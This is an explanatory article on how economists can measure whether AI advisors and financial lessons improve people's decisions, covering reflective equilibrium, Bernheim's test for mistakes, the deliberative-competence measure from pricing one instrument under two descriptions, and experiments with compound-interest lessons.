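# Measuring whether AI advisors improve or degrade people's decisions

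## What counts as a better decision

An AI advisor is an AI system that gives a person information or recommendations but leaves the final choice to them. It is often a general chatbot such as ChatGPT, which people ask about savings, pensions, insurance and health. Researchers can fairly easily observe whether people then decide differently, but it is harder to tell whether they decide better. Most of the tools for judging this come from behavioral welfare economics, the branch of economics that tries to assess people's well-being when their choices may contain mistakes.

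A worker who puts 3% of each paycheck into a retirement account asks a chatbot whether that is enough. The chatbot recommends more, the worker goes up to 6%, and a year later the balance is larger. The larger balance does not show that the worker chose well, because that depends on where the extra money came from. Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, discuss a similar case, in which an employer signs workers up for a savings plan by default and savings rise. The worker might put less into a college fund, or run up high-interest credit-card debt, which could easily cost more than the retirement account earns. Or the worker might spend less, perhaps on trips to see ageing parents. Bank records don't show how much those trips were worth, because that depends on the family, and even on how close the worker can feel to the parents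 over the phone.

Outsiders sometimes have reason to question people's choices, because people make mistakes, even about things that matter a great deal to them. Ludwig and colleagues cite a survey in which more than half of Americans aged 60 to 79 wished they had saved more when younger. But as Bernheim (2016) points out in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, treating regret as proof of error arbitrarily favours the later point of view over the earlier one. Ludwig and colleagues also give stronger evidence, from court summonses in New York City. In one analysis, 47% of the people who received a summons for a low-level offence failed to appear. When researchers redesigned the form to put the time and place near the top, failures to appear fell by 7 percentage points. The penalty for failing to appear had not changed, so at least some of those people had probably not understood the original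 form.

Any measure of better decisions therefore has to respect two facts at once: people make mistakes, and people want different things.

### Writing the mistake down

Ludwig and colleagues give the mistake a simple notation. Let $D(X)$ be the choice a person actually makes, where $X$ stands for everything relevant about the person and the situation, such as tastes, debts and family. Let $D^*(X)$ be the choice the same person would make at reflective equilibrium, that is, after fully considering the information available at the time. The error is the difference:

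$$\varepsilon(X) = D(X) - D^*(X)$$

For a savings rate, a negative error means the person saves too little by their own standards, and a positive error means they save too much.

"Reflective equilibrium" is a term from the philosopher John Rawls, who applied it to moral judgments. Ludwig and colleagues extend it to everyday decisions. Their standard does not require omniscience, so someone who buys a sensible fund just before a crash has not made an error by this standard. Nor does it require hard thinking. A person who reaches $D^*(X)$ because software did the arithmetic meets it as fully as one who spent a weekend on the problem. Understanding still matters indirectly, because one decision affects others. For example, a worker who does not realise that a default has cut their take-home pay may borrow to cover the gap.

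Much of the disagreement about how to help people comes down to what one assumes about $\varepsilon(X)$.

- **Revealed preference** is the standard method in economics of inferring what people want from what they choose. An analyst who relies on it takes the error to be zero, or too small to justify interfering. Both of the worker's savings rates then come out as correct by construction, the 3% before the advice and the 6% after it.
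- **Nudging** means changing how a choice is presented, for instance by changing the default, without removing any options. Someone who nudges people towards saving assumes that the error has the same sign for everybody. A softer version assumes only that the average error is large and has a known sign, and accepts that some people will end up worse off.
- **Recommender systems** suggest what similar people have chosen. Their designers implicitly assume that, among people with the same recorded features, errors average out to zero. If similar people share a mistake, the system passes it on.

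Defenders of nudging reasonably reply that anyone the nudge doesn't suit can opt out. Ludwig and colleagues answer that people often go along with a default mindlessly or in confusion, so their compliance is little evidence that it suits them. They also point out that someone facing eviction, or about to forgo a critical medical procedure because of its cost, might need to save less. Using machine learning to find the most persuasive nudge for each person doesn't solve this problem, because the designer has still decided in advance which direction to nudge people.

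Suppose three workers look identical in their employer's records. Each saved 3% of their pay and raised that to 6% after talking to a chatbot.

| Worker | Rate at reflective equilibrium | Error at 3% | Error at 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has no other savings | 8% | −5 | −2 |
| Has a spouse with a well-funded pension | 3% | 0 | +3 |
| Is paying off expensive card debt | 0% | +3 | +6 |

Average saving has doubled, but the total distance between what the workers save and what they would choose on full consideration has risen from 8 points to 11. Only one of the three is closer to that choice than before, and an analyst who sees only savings rates cannot tell which one. A recommender system trained on these workers' original choices would have suggested 3% to all of them, which suits the second worker and leaves the other two where they were.

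Nobody observes the second column. Ludwig and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest one imperfect check, which is to test whether a person's choice stays the same under new framings and suggestions.

### Finding mistakes without knowing what people want

Defining a mistake as a choice that goes against a person's true preferences is circular, because an analyst has to infer those preferences from the person's choices after excluding the mistaken ones. Bernheim, in work he began with the economist Antonio Rangel, avoids this problem by asking what the person understood about the options, which an analyst can check.

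The idea rests on a distinction between things people care about for their own sake and things they choose as a means. In Bernheim's example, a woman named Norma must pick one of two closed boxes. The red one contains apples and the yellow one pears. Norma looked inside earlier but misremembers, and thinks the yellow box holds bananas. She likes bananas better than apples, so she takes the yellow box. Her mistake is in her belief about which box leads to which fruit, not in her taste in fruit.

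A box in this example is an instrument: something chosen for what it leads to. Funds and insurance plans are instruments too, since hardly anyone wants a pension fund for its own sake. Characterization failure is misunderstanding which consequences an instrument leads to, even though the information was available. Norma has suffered one, but that alone does not make her choice a mistake, because she might like pears better than apples as well, in which case she got the right box for the wrong reason. Bernheim therefore requires two things before calling a choice a mistake:

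- the person mischaracterized the options, and
- there was another available option that the same person would have picked over the chosen one without the misunderstanding.

The same test applies to an example from Bernheim and Rangel. American visitors to London sometimes look left, see no traffic, and step in front of a vehicle coming from the right. An analyst can call this a mistake without a theory of the pedestrian's deepest aims, because the pedestrian thought the road was clear and would have waited if they had seen the vehicle.

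To apply this to money or insurance, the analyst compares a person's choices under two frames, which are different descriptions of the same options and consequences. In the complex frame, the usual one, the person has to work out the consequences, for example from an interest rate and a term. The simple frame states them directly. Someone who chooses the same way in both shows framing invariance. If the choices differ, and there is evidence that the person misunderstood the complex frame, the analyst sets aside the complex-frame choices and treats the simple-frame ones as showing what the person wants. The choices that remain make up the welfare-relevant domain. The analyst can then judge the other choices against these and express the difference in money.

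The analyst must have evidence of misunderstanding. Bernheim criticizes a well-known study of sales tax by Raj Chetty, Adam Looney and Kory Kroft on this point. Shoppers bought less when the posted price included the tax than when the store added it at the register. The study's own survey of shoppers leaving the store found that they knew about the tax, even though the natural reading is that they overlooked it when it was added at the register. They may have known about the tax but failed to call it to mind, or the two displays may have made different considerations salient without any misunderstanding in either. Comparing choices between frames can't show which explanation is right, so the analyst also needs something like a factual quiz on what the options lead to.

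A more radical objection is that human reasoning may be so defective that it taints every choice about means, including those in the simple frame. Bernheim replies that the evidence points to failures in limited areas. This seems right for a choice involving a stated sum of money on a stated date. It seems less convincing for a choice between two treatments whose side effects the patient has never experienced, because the argument depends on people being familiar with the consequences of their options.

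Bernheim also doubts that each person has the single right answer that $D^*(X)$ seems to imply. In Bernheim's view, people weigh the many aspects of their experience only when a choice forces them to, and the result can differ from day to day. If the most someone would pay for an object varies from 3 to 5 dollars, depending on which of several perfectly clear descriptions they see, the analyst should conclude only that the object is worth between 3 and 5 dollars to them. More generally, Bernheim counts one option as unambiguously better than another only if the person never chooses the other when the first is available. Some changes in behavior that follow an AI advisor's advice therefore can't be classed as better or worse. For example, if a worker's considered savings rate is anywhere from 5% to 7%, the worker's choices can't show whether advice that moves the rate from 5% to 6% is an improvement.

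### Who is asking, and what they ask about

An AI advisor leaves the final say to the person, unlike a robo-advisor, an automated service that picks and manages a client's investment portfolio. A robo-advisor's client makes one large decision, to hand the money over, while a chatbot's user also makes all the later decisions and can ignore the advice, follow half of it or misread it. In *Brave New World?*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2025) argues for AI-powered "choice engines" partly because they can help people overcome missing information and bias while preserving their autonomy. Sunstein also warns that these engines might have biases of their own, or serve self-interested actors who exploit users' biases.

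The best recent figures on financial guidance come from a Gallup poll. Kemp reports in *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* that 18% of US adults who had sought financial guidance in the past year had asked an AI tool. About three-quarters of adults had sought any guidance, so that is roughly 14% of all adults. Guidance-seekers more often used internet research (73%) or professional advisors (32%). About one in four Gen Z adults and millennials had used AI, compared with 7% of baby boomers. Morga (2026), covering the same poll in *Some US adults are using AI for financial guidance*, reports that fewer people used robo-advisors than AI tools. Only 3% of US adults had a great deal of confidence in AI's financial expertise.

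Other estimates of how many people use AI for financial advice vary widely. *The Early Adopters* (Walster and Waters) puts use of chatbots for this purpose at 3% in 2024 and 7% in 2025, while *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice* (Blumberg, 2026) mentions a 2025 survey in which more than half of respondents had asked AI for financial advice. Some of the variation probably comes from whom the pollsters ask and over what period. For example, *The Early Adopters* also cites a figure of 66%, but it covers only people who had already used generative AI.

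Health questions seem to be more common. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, in which 49% used chatbots and 20% used them for medical advice. In May, the health-policy organisation KFF (2026) asked more broadly about "health information and advice" and found that 29% used AI for it at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. An earlier KFF poll, *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), found that 32% had done so in the past year.

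*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) reports that nearly all the people who use chatbots for health find the information helpful. Their satisfaction does not measure whether they make better decisions. People can find an answer helpful because it is clear, quick or reassuring, even if it is wrong. Bernheim worries more generally that an honest self-report about happiness can leave out something that matters to a person's choice. For example, Norma says at a party that she would be happier with wine, but she takes a soda because she has to drive home.

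### Advice, take-up and welfare

Studies of AI advisors measure at least three things: whether the advice is good, whether people follow it, and whether those people end up better off by their own standards. A good result on one does not imply a good result on the others.

Ludwig and colleagues give a small example of the difference between whether advice is good and whether people follow it. In a classic experiment, researchers asked college students to imagine running an airline that had spent $9 million of a $10 million budget on a plane that radar cannot detect, when a rival brought out a better and cheaper one. 85% said they would spend the last million. When the researchers left out the money already spent, most said they would not. Ludwig and colleagues gave the problem to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which correctly advised ignoring the money already spent. They ask whether seeing that advice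 would change students' minds, but leave the question open.

People can also act on a modest recommendation when a more ambitious one would lead them to do nothing. In Save More Tomorrow, a retirement programme designed by Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi, a human consultant met workers one by one, using planning software that most often recommended the highest savings rate the plan allowed. The consultant noticed that the average worker did nothing after hearing this number. So the consultant first asked workers how willing they were to save more, and capped the recommended increase at 5 percent unless they wanted to go further.

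Of the workers who met the consultant, 28% raised their contributions at once, 56% chose to start at their next pay raise, and 16% chose no increase. An evaluator who scores take-up or savings would count that 16% as failures. Some of them may have been right to say no because they had card debt to clear or a spouse with a good pension, while others may have misunderstood what they were turning down. To tell these groups apart, the evaluator would need to measure what each worker understood and wanted.

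## Measuring error by pricing one thing described two ways

In *Evaluating Deliberative Competence*, Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi (2022) use two prices to learn both what a person understood and what they wanted. They ask for the most the person would pay for an instrument when it is described in a complex way, and for the most they would pay when the same instrument is described simply. Someone who understands the complex description should give the same price both times. If the prices differ, the difference is roughly the most that the misunderstanding can cost that person in one purchase.

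Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi built the method for what they call opportunity-neutral interventions, which influence choices without changing the options. Financial education, nudges and advice are all examples, and the economists tried the method on lessons about compound interest. *Evaluating Deliberative Competence* (2021), the discussion paper on which the journal article is based, sets out the definitions and proofs at length.

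### Two valuations of one instrument

A reservation valuation is the highest price at which a person would still take an instrument. Let $r_c$ be the reservation valuation in the complex frame and $r_s$ the one in the simple frame. To define them exactly, Ambuehl and colleagues use a utility function $V(m, i, f)$. Here $m$ is money received (negative if the person pays), $i$ is 1 if the person takes the instrument and 0 if not, and $f$ is the frame, either $c$ or $s$. The reservation valuation is the price that makes taking the instrument exactly as attractive as leaving it:

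$$V(-r_f, 1, f) = V(0, 0, f)$$

$V$ includes whatever the person believes the instrument will do. It can therefore differ between frames even though the instrument is the same.

Deliberative competence is the negative of the distance between the two valuations:

$$DC = -\,|r_c - r_s|$$

The best possible score is zero. The minus sign is there only so that a higher number means better decisions.

In one example, a $10 investment earns 2% a day, compounded daily, for 36 days. The complex frame gives the person those terms, and the simple frame gives them "$20 in 36 days". The investment grows to about $20.40, so the two descriptions differ by only 40 cents. If someone values the simple version at $15 today but the complex version at $11, their score is 11 − 15 = −4. To compare instruments of different sizes, the analyst can divide the $4 gap by the $20 payout, which gives 20 cents per dollar.

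This person values a future dollar at 75 cents, so pricing the investment at $11 suggests that they expect it to pay about $14.67. Someone equally impatient who forgot about compounding and just added 20 cents a day would expect $17.20 and offer $12.90, for a gap of $2.10. The analyst can measure each person's error from their two prices, without knowing which mistake they made or having a theory of how people misjudge interest.

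The analyst also doesn't need a view on how patient people ought to be. Someone who prices both versions at $19 has a gap of zero, and so does someone who prices both at $8. The method therefore works even though people want different things. In the earlier example of three workers who all saved 3% of their pay, nobody could observe the rate each would choose on full consideration. The simple-frame valuation gives the analyst an observable substitute for each person's missing benchmark.

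The price people give in the simple frame is a good stand-in for what the thing is worth to them only if they understand that frame. Ambuehl and colleagues first assume this, then examine how much of the method still works if other mistakes affect the simple-frame answers too.

### Why the gap is money

A gap between two stated prices is not obviously a loss. It becomes one when somebody offers the instrument for sale at a price between them. Here is what happens to the person who would pay up to $11 for the investment and up to $15 for "$20 in 36 days":

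| Price in dollars | Decision on the investment | Decision if described simply | Loss in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | buys | buys | 0 |
| 12 | refuses | buys | 3 |
| 13 | refuses | buys | 2 |
| 14 | refuses | buys | 1 |
| 16 | refuses | refuses | 0 |

At a price of $13, the person turns down something they consider worth $15 and so forgoes a gain of $2. At $10 or $16, the misunderstanding does no harm because it doesn't change the decision. The loss is greatest just above $11, where it approaches the whole $4.

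The same reasoning applies to people who overvalue an investment. If this person had priced it at $19, they would buy it at $17 and overpay by $2, because it is worth only $15 to them. Their largest loss would again be $4, at a price of $19.

When the price $p$ lies between $r_c$ and $r_s$, the person loses $|r_s - p|$. At any other price they lose nothing. The loss grows as $p$ moves away from $r_s$, reaching a maximum of $|r_c - r_s|$ at $p = r_c$.

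An analyst may care more about the expected loss than the largest one, and for that they need to know how likely each price is. If prices are uniformly distributed with density $h$ over a range that includes both valuations, the expected loss is

$$\int_{\min(r_c,\,r_s)}^{\max(r_c,\,r_s)} h\,|r_s - p|\,dp = \frac{h}{2}\,(r_c - r_s)^2$$

If every price from $0 to $20 is equally likely, there is a 20% chance that the price falls between $11 and $15. The average loss within that range is $2, so the expected loss is 40 cents. A gap of $8 would have an expected loss of $1.60, four times as much, because doubling the gap doubles both the chance of a wrong decision and its average cost.

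These calculations treat a dollar as equally valuable to the person whether or not they have bought the instrument. Without that simplification, the analyst has to start from utility. Expected welfare, for someone who buys whenever the price is at or below $r$, is

$$W(r) = \int_0^{r} V(-p,1,s)\,h(p)\,dp + \int_r^{\infty} V(0,0,s)\,h(p)\,dp$$

The loss from misunderstanding is $W(r_s) - W(r_c)$, where both terms use the simple-frame utility function because the simple-frame choices make up the welfare-relevant domain. The analyst converts this loss into money by dividing by the marginal utility of money. Ambuehl and colleagues prove that, for small gaps, the expected loss is approximately $\frac{h(r_s)}{2}(r_c - r_s)^2$. This holds for any smooth distribution of prices, because such a distribution is nearly flat over a narrow enough range. They also prove that the largest loss is approximately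 $|r_c - r_s|$.

The expected loss has no term proportional to the gap, because someone whose valuation is slightly off makes wrong decisions only at prices close to $r_s$, where buying and refusing are almost equally good.

Ambuehl and colleagues prefer the absolute gap to its square because a few extreme answers can dominate an average of squares. The absolute gap is also in dollars, while converting the square to dollars requires knowing the distribution of prices. Experimenters set that distribution in the laboratory, but they rarely know which prices people will face elsewhere.

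Averaging the gaps and averaging their squares can rank advisors differently. Suppose one advisor leaves two users with gaps of $2 each, while another leaves one user with no gap and the other with a gap of $3.60. The second advisor has the smaller average gap, $1.80 against $2, but the larger average square, 6.48 against 4. An analyst who worries about occasional serious errors might report both figures.

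Even the absolute gap measures exposure to loss rather than actual loss. If the investment always sells for $10, a person who values it at $11 instead of $15 still buys it and loses nothing.

### Averaging gaps instead of valuations

An analyst with data on many people has to calculate the size of each person's gap first and then average the gaps. Suppose two people both value "$20 in 36 days" at $15, but one prices the investment at $11 and the other at $19. Each person's gap is $4, so the average gap is $4. An analyst who compares average valuations instead will find no error, because the two people price the investment at $15 on average.

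This is also why a shift in the supposedly correct direction can be misleading. Suppose a persuasive advisor talks everyone into valuing the investment $4 more highly. The first person moves from $11 to $15, which closes their gap. The second moves from $19 to $23, which doubles theirs to $8. Average valuations have risen, as an analyst who believes that people underestimate compound interest would hope, but the average gap is still $4. In the published experiment, Ambuehl and colleagues found that two courses looked equally good when judged by changes in behavior and scores on a financial quiz, but only one had reduced the average error.

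Imprecise answers cause a different problem. Someone who understands everything might say $15 on one occasion and $14 on another, and would then appear to have a gap of $1. These errors don't cancel out when the analyst averages absolute values, so they make everybody look somewhat less competent. Ambuehl and colleagues estimated the imprecision from simple-frame answers alone, by comparing what each participant would pay, per dollar of payout, for $20 and for $18 after the same delay. These two figures should be close, so the differences between them show how imprecise people are. The differences were too small to explain all the cases in which participants seemed to overestimate compound interest.

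In a randomized experiment, the noise should inflate the gaps in both groups by about the same amount, so comparing the groups is still fair unless the advisor also changes how carefully people answer.

### What if the simple frame is biased too?

Taking $15 today instead of $20 in 36 days is a very bad deal, equivalent to borrowing at more than 1,700% a year. Participants in the experiments discounted payments about this steeply even when the payments were described simply. Ambuehl and colleagues take this as a sign that something other than considered impatience influenced their choices.

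They discuss two possible mistakes that would lower the valuation in the simple frame as well as in the complex one: present bias, which means putting extra weight on the present relative to all later dates, and unwarranted doubt about whether the experimenter will pay. In either case, the benchmark the analyst uses to judge people's mistakes would itself contain mistakes.

To see what this does to the gap, let $y_0$ be the person's future outcomes without the instrument and $y_s$ the outcomes with it. Let $y_c$ be the outcomes the person expects after reading the complex description, and let $v$ be the value they attach to future outcomes. Ordinary impatience multiplies future value by $\delta$. Present bias multiplies it again by $\beta$, which is less than 1. The person also believes that the instrument will work only with probability $\pi$, when in fact it is certain to. If the price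 is small relative to current income, the two valuations are approximately

$$r_s \approx A\,\pi\beta\delta\,[v(y_s) - v(y_0)], \qquad r_c \approx A\,\pi\beta\delta\,[v(y_c) - v(y_0)]$$

where $A$ converts utility into current dollars. Subtracting one from the other gives the observed gap:

$$|r_c - r_s| \approx A\,\pi\beta\delta\,|v(y_c) - v(y_s)|$$

Now imagine that somebody cures the present bias and the doubt, but leaves the misunderstanding of the instrument alone. Both $\pi$ and $\beta$ become 1, and the gap becomes $A\,\delta\,|v(y_c) - v(y_s)|$. The new gap is the observed one multiplied by a constant:

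$$K = \frac{1}{\pi\beta}$$

The person in the example might believe there is a one-in-ten chance that the money never arrives and mark down every later payment by a sixth because of present bias. Together these reduce the value of a future dollar to 75 cents, which explains why the person prices "$20 in 36 days" at $15. Without the two biases, and ignoring any ordinary impatience over five weeks, they would value "$20 in 36 days" at $20 and the investment at the $14.67 they expect from it. The gap would be $5.33 instead of $4, so K is four-thirds.

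K depends neither on the instrument nor on how badly the person misunderstands it, so an advisor that halves the observed gap also halves the gap that would remain after curing the other biases. An analyst needs estimates of those biases to work out the corrected loss in dollars, but can rank the advisors for this person and compare their effects in percentage terms without them, even without knowing that the other biases exist. The same conclusions hold for the squared measure, where the constant is K squared.

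Ambuehl and colleagues prove a more general version, in which a function $\phi(y)$ sums up everything the person cares about apart from current money. For a small instrument, the valuation in frame $f$ is approximately

$$r_f \approx \frac{V_\phi}{V_m}\;\nabla\phi(y_0)\cdot(y_f - y_0)$$

The fraction is the ratio of two marginal utilities. It acts as an exchange rate, giving the amount of money the person would pay for one more unit of $\phi$. The rest of the expression is the amount of $\phi$ they expect from the instrument. Misunderstanding the instrument changes the expected amount. Present bias and general distrust change the exchange rate equally in both frames. If $U$ is the utility function the person would have without the other biases, then $K$ is the exchange rate under $U$ divided by the exchange rate under $V$.

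### Partial and idealized welfare analysis

The choice between V and U reflects a disagreement about what an analyst should do when people have several biases at once.

Most behavioral economists study one bias and treat the person as otherwise faultless. Ambuehl and colleagues call this partial welfare analysis. It can lead to seriously wrong conclusions, because one mistake sometimes offsets another. Their example is people who underestimate compound interest but are also so averse to debt that they refuse student loans that would benefit them. Teaching these people how quickly debt grows may put them off borrowing even more. An analyst who accounts for both biases might conclude that it would be better to mislead them about interest.

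Ambuehl and colleagues think that conclusion is a mistake because the analyst has considered every bias but only one remedy. It would make more sense to teach people how interest works and address debt aversion another way, such as by subsidizing worthwhile loans. They compare this to repairing a satellite launcher, where the guidance team assumes the propulsion team will fix the engines, so it doesn't design around their current faults. Idealized welfare analysis likewise values a reduction in one kind of mistake as if other people were going to correct the rest.

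A practical reason to use idealized analysis is that its remedies fit together. *Peer Advice on Financial Decisions* (Ambuehl, Bernheim and colleagues, 2018) points out that analysts can't coherently combine remedies from partial analysis, since each presupposes that the others are unnecessary. Because K is constant, analysts can do the idealized analysis using the gap they already have, without building a complete model of human error.

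The weakness of idealized analysis is that the other repairs may never happen. Suppose an AI advisor correctly explains loan interest to a student who is afraid of debt, and the student then turns down a loan that would have paid for a valuable degree. The student's gap has shrunk, so the advisor gets a better score, yet the student is worse off. Idealized analysis shows whether the advisor did its own part well. But someone deciding whether to offer the advisor to students next year also needs to know what happens while the fear of debt remains, which deliberative competence cannot show.

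### When advice changes the simple-frame answers

K has to be the same for everyone the analyst compares. A lesson or conversation can violate this condition by changing how people feel about the future in general. For example, someone who has just learned about compound interest may give more attention to all later payments, however they are described. The analyst can check for this by testing whether the intervention changed valuations in the simple frame, as it did in one of the two main experiments.

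An advisor might teach the person in the example nothing about compounding but make them feel more positive about waiting. Suppose their valuation of "$20 in 36 days" rises from $15 to $18. They still expect the investment to pay $14.67, so the price they put on it rises in the same proportion, from $11 to $13.20. The gap between the two valuations grows from $4 to $4.80, which makes the score worse even though the person understands the investment exactly as well as before.

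To correct for this, Ambuehl and colleagues divide the gap by the simple-frame valuation. When the only consequence is a sum of money, they also multiply by the payout, so that the analyst can add up results for different instruments:

$$\text{corrected gap} = \frac{y_s - y_0}{r_s}\;|r_c - r_s|$$

For the person in the example, this gives 20/15 × 4 before the conversation and 20/18 × 4.80 after it. Both come to $5.33, so the false deterioration disappears. Curing the two biases directly gave the same figure earlier. In effect, the correction converts present dollars to future dollars, which don't depend on how steeply the person discounts. For the squared measure, the analyst squares the adjustment factor too.

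The correction is undefined for anyone who says the simply described payment is worth nothing to them, and Ambuehl and colleagues had to leave out one participant for that reason. People with very low valuations get very large corrected gaps, which makes averages less stable. When an instrument has several kinds of consequence, as a health plan does, the adjustment factor varies between instruments in a way the analyst can't observe. The analyst can still compare two advisors on a single plan, but has no simple way to add up the results over many plans.

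The correction also depends on Ambuehl and colleagues' assumption that the intervention has no effect on U, the preferences the person would have without biases. Under that assumption, any change in the simple-frame valuations must come from undiagnosed biases. This is plausible for a short video about interest rates, but less so for an advisor that talks with someone for weeks about what they want from retirement and may change their mind about it. An advisor that persuaded someone to pay $25 now for $20 later under both descriptions would also get a perfect score, with or without the correction. Analysts should therefore report the simple-frame valuations alongside the gap.

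### Where the mathematics stops holding

For K to be constant, preferences must meet two conditions. The first is separability, which means that everything apart from current money enters utility through the single function $\phi(y)$, so the amount of cash someone has today doesn't affect how they weigh one later consequence against another. Many standard models of saving and risk satisfy it. It could fail for a family choosing a health plan if being short of cash this month makes them give more weight to a low deductible relative to a wide choice of doctors.

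The other condition is that the remaining biases do not change $\phi$. They may change how a person trades cash against health, but not how the person combines different health outcomes into an overall judgment. Present bias meets this condition because it scales down all future consequences together, but exaggerating small probabilities violates it by inflating rare outcomes relative to common ones. This is a serious restriction for insurance, which people buy mainly because of rare outcomes.

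The proofs also rely on approximations that are accurate only when the stakes are small. For someone with logarithmic utility and the same present bias and doubt as before, removing those biases multiplies the gap by 1.33 when the instrument is worth little. If the person values the instrument at 26% of their current resources in the simple frame and 18% in the complex frame, removing the biases multiplies the gap by about 1.23. K therefore varies with the size of the instrument, which makes comparisons between large and small instruments less reliable. The discrepancy is modest here, but decisions about pensions can involve much larger shares of what people own.

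Risk makes the problem worse because the general proof takes the limit as all the consequences of an instrument shrink towards zero, where risk aversion stops mattering. Ambuehl and colleagues acknowledge that this is a concern wherever risk aversion is central. For people who maximize expected utility, they avoid it by assuming only that the price is small relative to current resources, as in the example with present bias. This allows large risks, provided that the premium is modest.

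The hardest problem is adding up results for different people. Simply summing dollars already implies that a dollar matters equally whoever gets it, an assumption the analyst can replace with explicit weights. But the other biases introduce weights that nobody chose. Let $k = 1/K$, so that $k = \pi\beta$ in the example and each person's observed gap is $k$ times their idealized gap. Across a group of people,

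$$\text{mean observed gap} = \bar{k} \times \text{mean idealized gap} + \operatorname{cov}(k,\ \text{idealized gap})$$

People with strong present bias have a low $k$, so their misunderstandings count for less in the observed average. This can reverse a ranking. Suppose that a patient person has a $k$ of 1 and a present-biased person has a $k$ of 0.5, and that each starts with an idealized gap of 4 dollars. Advisor X helps the patient one and advisor Y helps the present-biased one:

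| Gap that remains, in dollars | Patient person | Present-biased person | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor X, idealized | 3.00 | 4.00 | 3.50 |
| Advisor X, observed | 3.00 | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| Advisor Y, idealized | 4.00 | 2.50 | 3.25 |
| Advisor Y, observed | 4.00 | 1.25 | 2.63 |

Advisor Y does more good on the idealized measure, but the observed averages favour X.

If the covariance were zero, the observed averages would give both the correct ranking of advisors and the correct percentage differences between them. Ambuehl and colleagues call that assumption rather strong, because people prone to one bias tend to be prone to others. The ranking alone requires only a weaker assumption, that the covariance rises and falls with the average loss. They argue that this should hold because the correlation between biases reflects stable traits, which a lesson is unlikely to change.

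That argument works if the covariance is positive. But if the people who misunderstand most are also the most present-biased, they have the lowest $k$, and the covariance is negative. A larger average loss then tends to make the covariance more negative, which makes the ranking less reliable. The ranking still holds if each advisor shrinks everybody's gap by the same percentage, because the observed and idealized averages then shrink by that percentage too. It may fail when advisors help different kinds of people, as X and Y do.

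Analysts can check for this in their data. Present bias and distrust of the payer both lower the simple-frame valuation, so Ambuehl and colleagues sort participants into four groups by that valuation and compare interventions within each group. If an advisor does better in all four groups, the hidden weights probably don't explain its lead. The check can't detect biases that leave simple-frame valuations unchanged.

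## The compound-interest experiments that tested the measure

Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi tried the measure on two versions of a lesson on compound interest, in separate experiments called A and B. Only the version in Experiment B included practice and feedback.

### The lessons and the tasks

Both experiments took place on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short jobs for pay. Ambuehl and colleagues recruited 504 US adults for Experiment A in April and May 2014, and 401 for Experiment B in October 2018. They excluded people who contradicted themselves when choosing between payments, which left 455 people in Experiment A and 348 in Experiment B.

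The lesson in Experiment A was a narrated slide video, taken almost word for word from an investment guide by Burton Malkiel and Charles Ellis. It explained how interest earns further interest and taught the rule of 72, a shortcut for estimating how long an investment takes to double. Dividing 72 by the percentage interest rate gives the approximate number of periods, so money that earns 2% a day doubles in about 36 days. The control group watched a similar video about index funds.

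For Experiment B, the economists split the video into three parts and added practice problems with automated feedback after each part. If a wrong answer matched the result of ignoring compounding, the program explained the mistake and suggested how to start the correct calculation. Participants had to answer the last two of the six problems correctly to continue. The control group had a lesson on diversification, also with practice and feedback.

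Participants then priced ten future payments, each described in both the complex and the simple frame. The payments ranged from $12 to $20 and were due in 36 or 72 days. One was described as $14 in 36 days in the simple frame, and as the proceeds of 90 cents invested at 8% a day for 36 days in the complex frame. To find each price, the economists showed participants a list of choices between the future payment and an immediate sum that fell from $20 to zero in steps of $2. The point at which someone switched to the future payment gave a rough price, and a second list narrowed it to within 20 cents. The tasks came in random order, and nobody told participants that some were equivalent.

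Finally, participants answered five questions about compound interest and five about the control group's topic. They knew from the start that they had a 75% chance of being paid according to one randomly selected choice and a 25% chance of being paid $1 for each correct test answer. They earned about $23 on average, including a fixed $10, for a session of just over an hour. Participants could use calculators, websites or other people's help, as they could with a real financial decision.

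The design favoured the lessons in one respect, because the economists chose periods of 36 and 72 days to make the rule of 72 easy to apply.

### What each measure showed

Evaluators of financial education usually test people's knowledge, or check whether behavior moves in the direction that would correct a suspected bias. Here the suspected bias was exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how fast compound interest makes money grow. The 2021 discussion paper gives the following results, with prices and competence in cents per dollar of future payment:

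| Average result | A: control | A: video | B: control | B: video with practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test score | 39% | 68% | 37% | 69% |
| Price in the complex frame | 58.9 | 73.3 | 60.2 | 75.4 |
| Price in the simple frame | 72.3 | 72.7 | 72.5 | 80.4 |
| Deliberative competence | −24.4 | −22.9 | −25.7 | −18.6 |

An evaluator who looked only at the first two rows would conclude that both lessons worked well and that practice added nothing. The price increases don't look excessive. In an earlier version of the study, Ambuehl and colleagues used another team's estimate of the typical bias to calculate that correcting it would raise valuations by about 40%, while the video in Experiment A raised them by 24%.

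The results differ when measured by deliberative competence. In Experiment B, the average gap between a person's two prices fell by 7.1 cents, which removed about 28% of the initial loss. In Experiment A, it fell by only 1.6 cents, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

The lesson in Experiment B also raised prices in the simple frame by about 8 cents, so Ambuehl and colleagues applied their correction for such shifts. The correction reduced the gap in Experiment B by about a third, from 37.5 to 25.5 cents. It increased the gap in Experiment A slightly, from 34.6 to 37.2 cents, though this change too could easily be due to chance.

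There is stronger evidence that the lesson in Experiment B works than that it works better than the one in Experiment A. The uncorrected effects differ by 5.5 cents, with a 95% margin of error of about 6 cents either way, based on the standard errors in the discussion paper. This difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The corrected effects differ by nearly 15 cents, with a margin of about 10 cents, which is much more convincing evidence of a difference.

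Another weakness is that the economists did not randomly assign people to one lesson or the other. They ran the experiments more than four years apart, and the participants in Experiment A were on average five years younger and had lower incomes. The economists pooled the data in a separate analysis and concluded that differences between the lessons, rather than between the participants, explain the results. A single experiment with both lessons would have tested this more directly.

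### How a lesson can correct the average and leave the errors

The video in Experiment A almost eliminated the average bias. In the control group, people priced the investments 13 cents lower, on average, than the equivalent simple payments. After the video, the two average prices were less than a cent apart. Yet the typical person's two prices still differed by about 23 cents.

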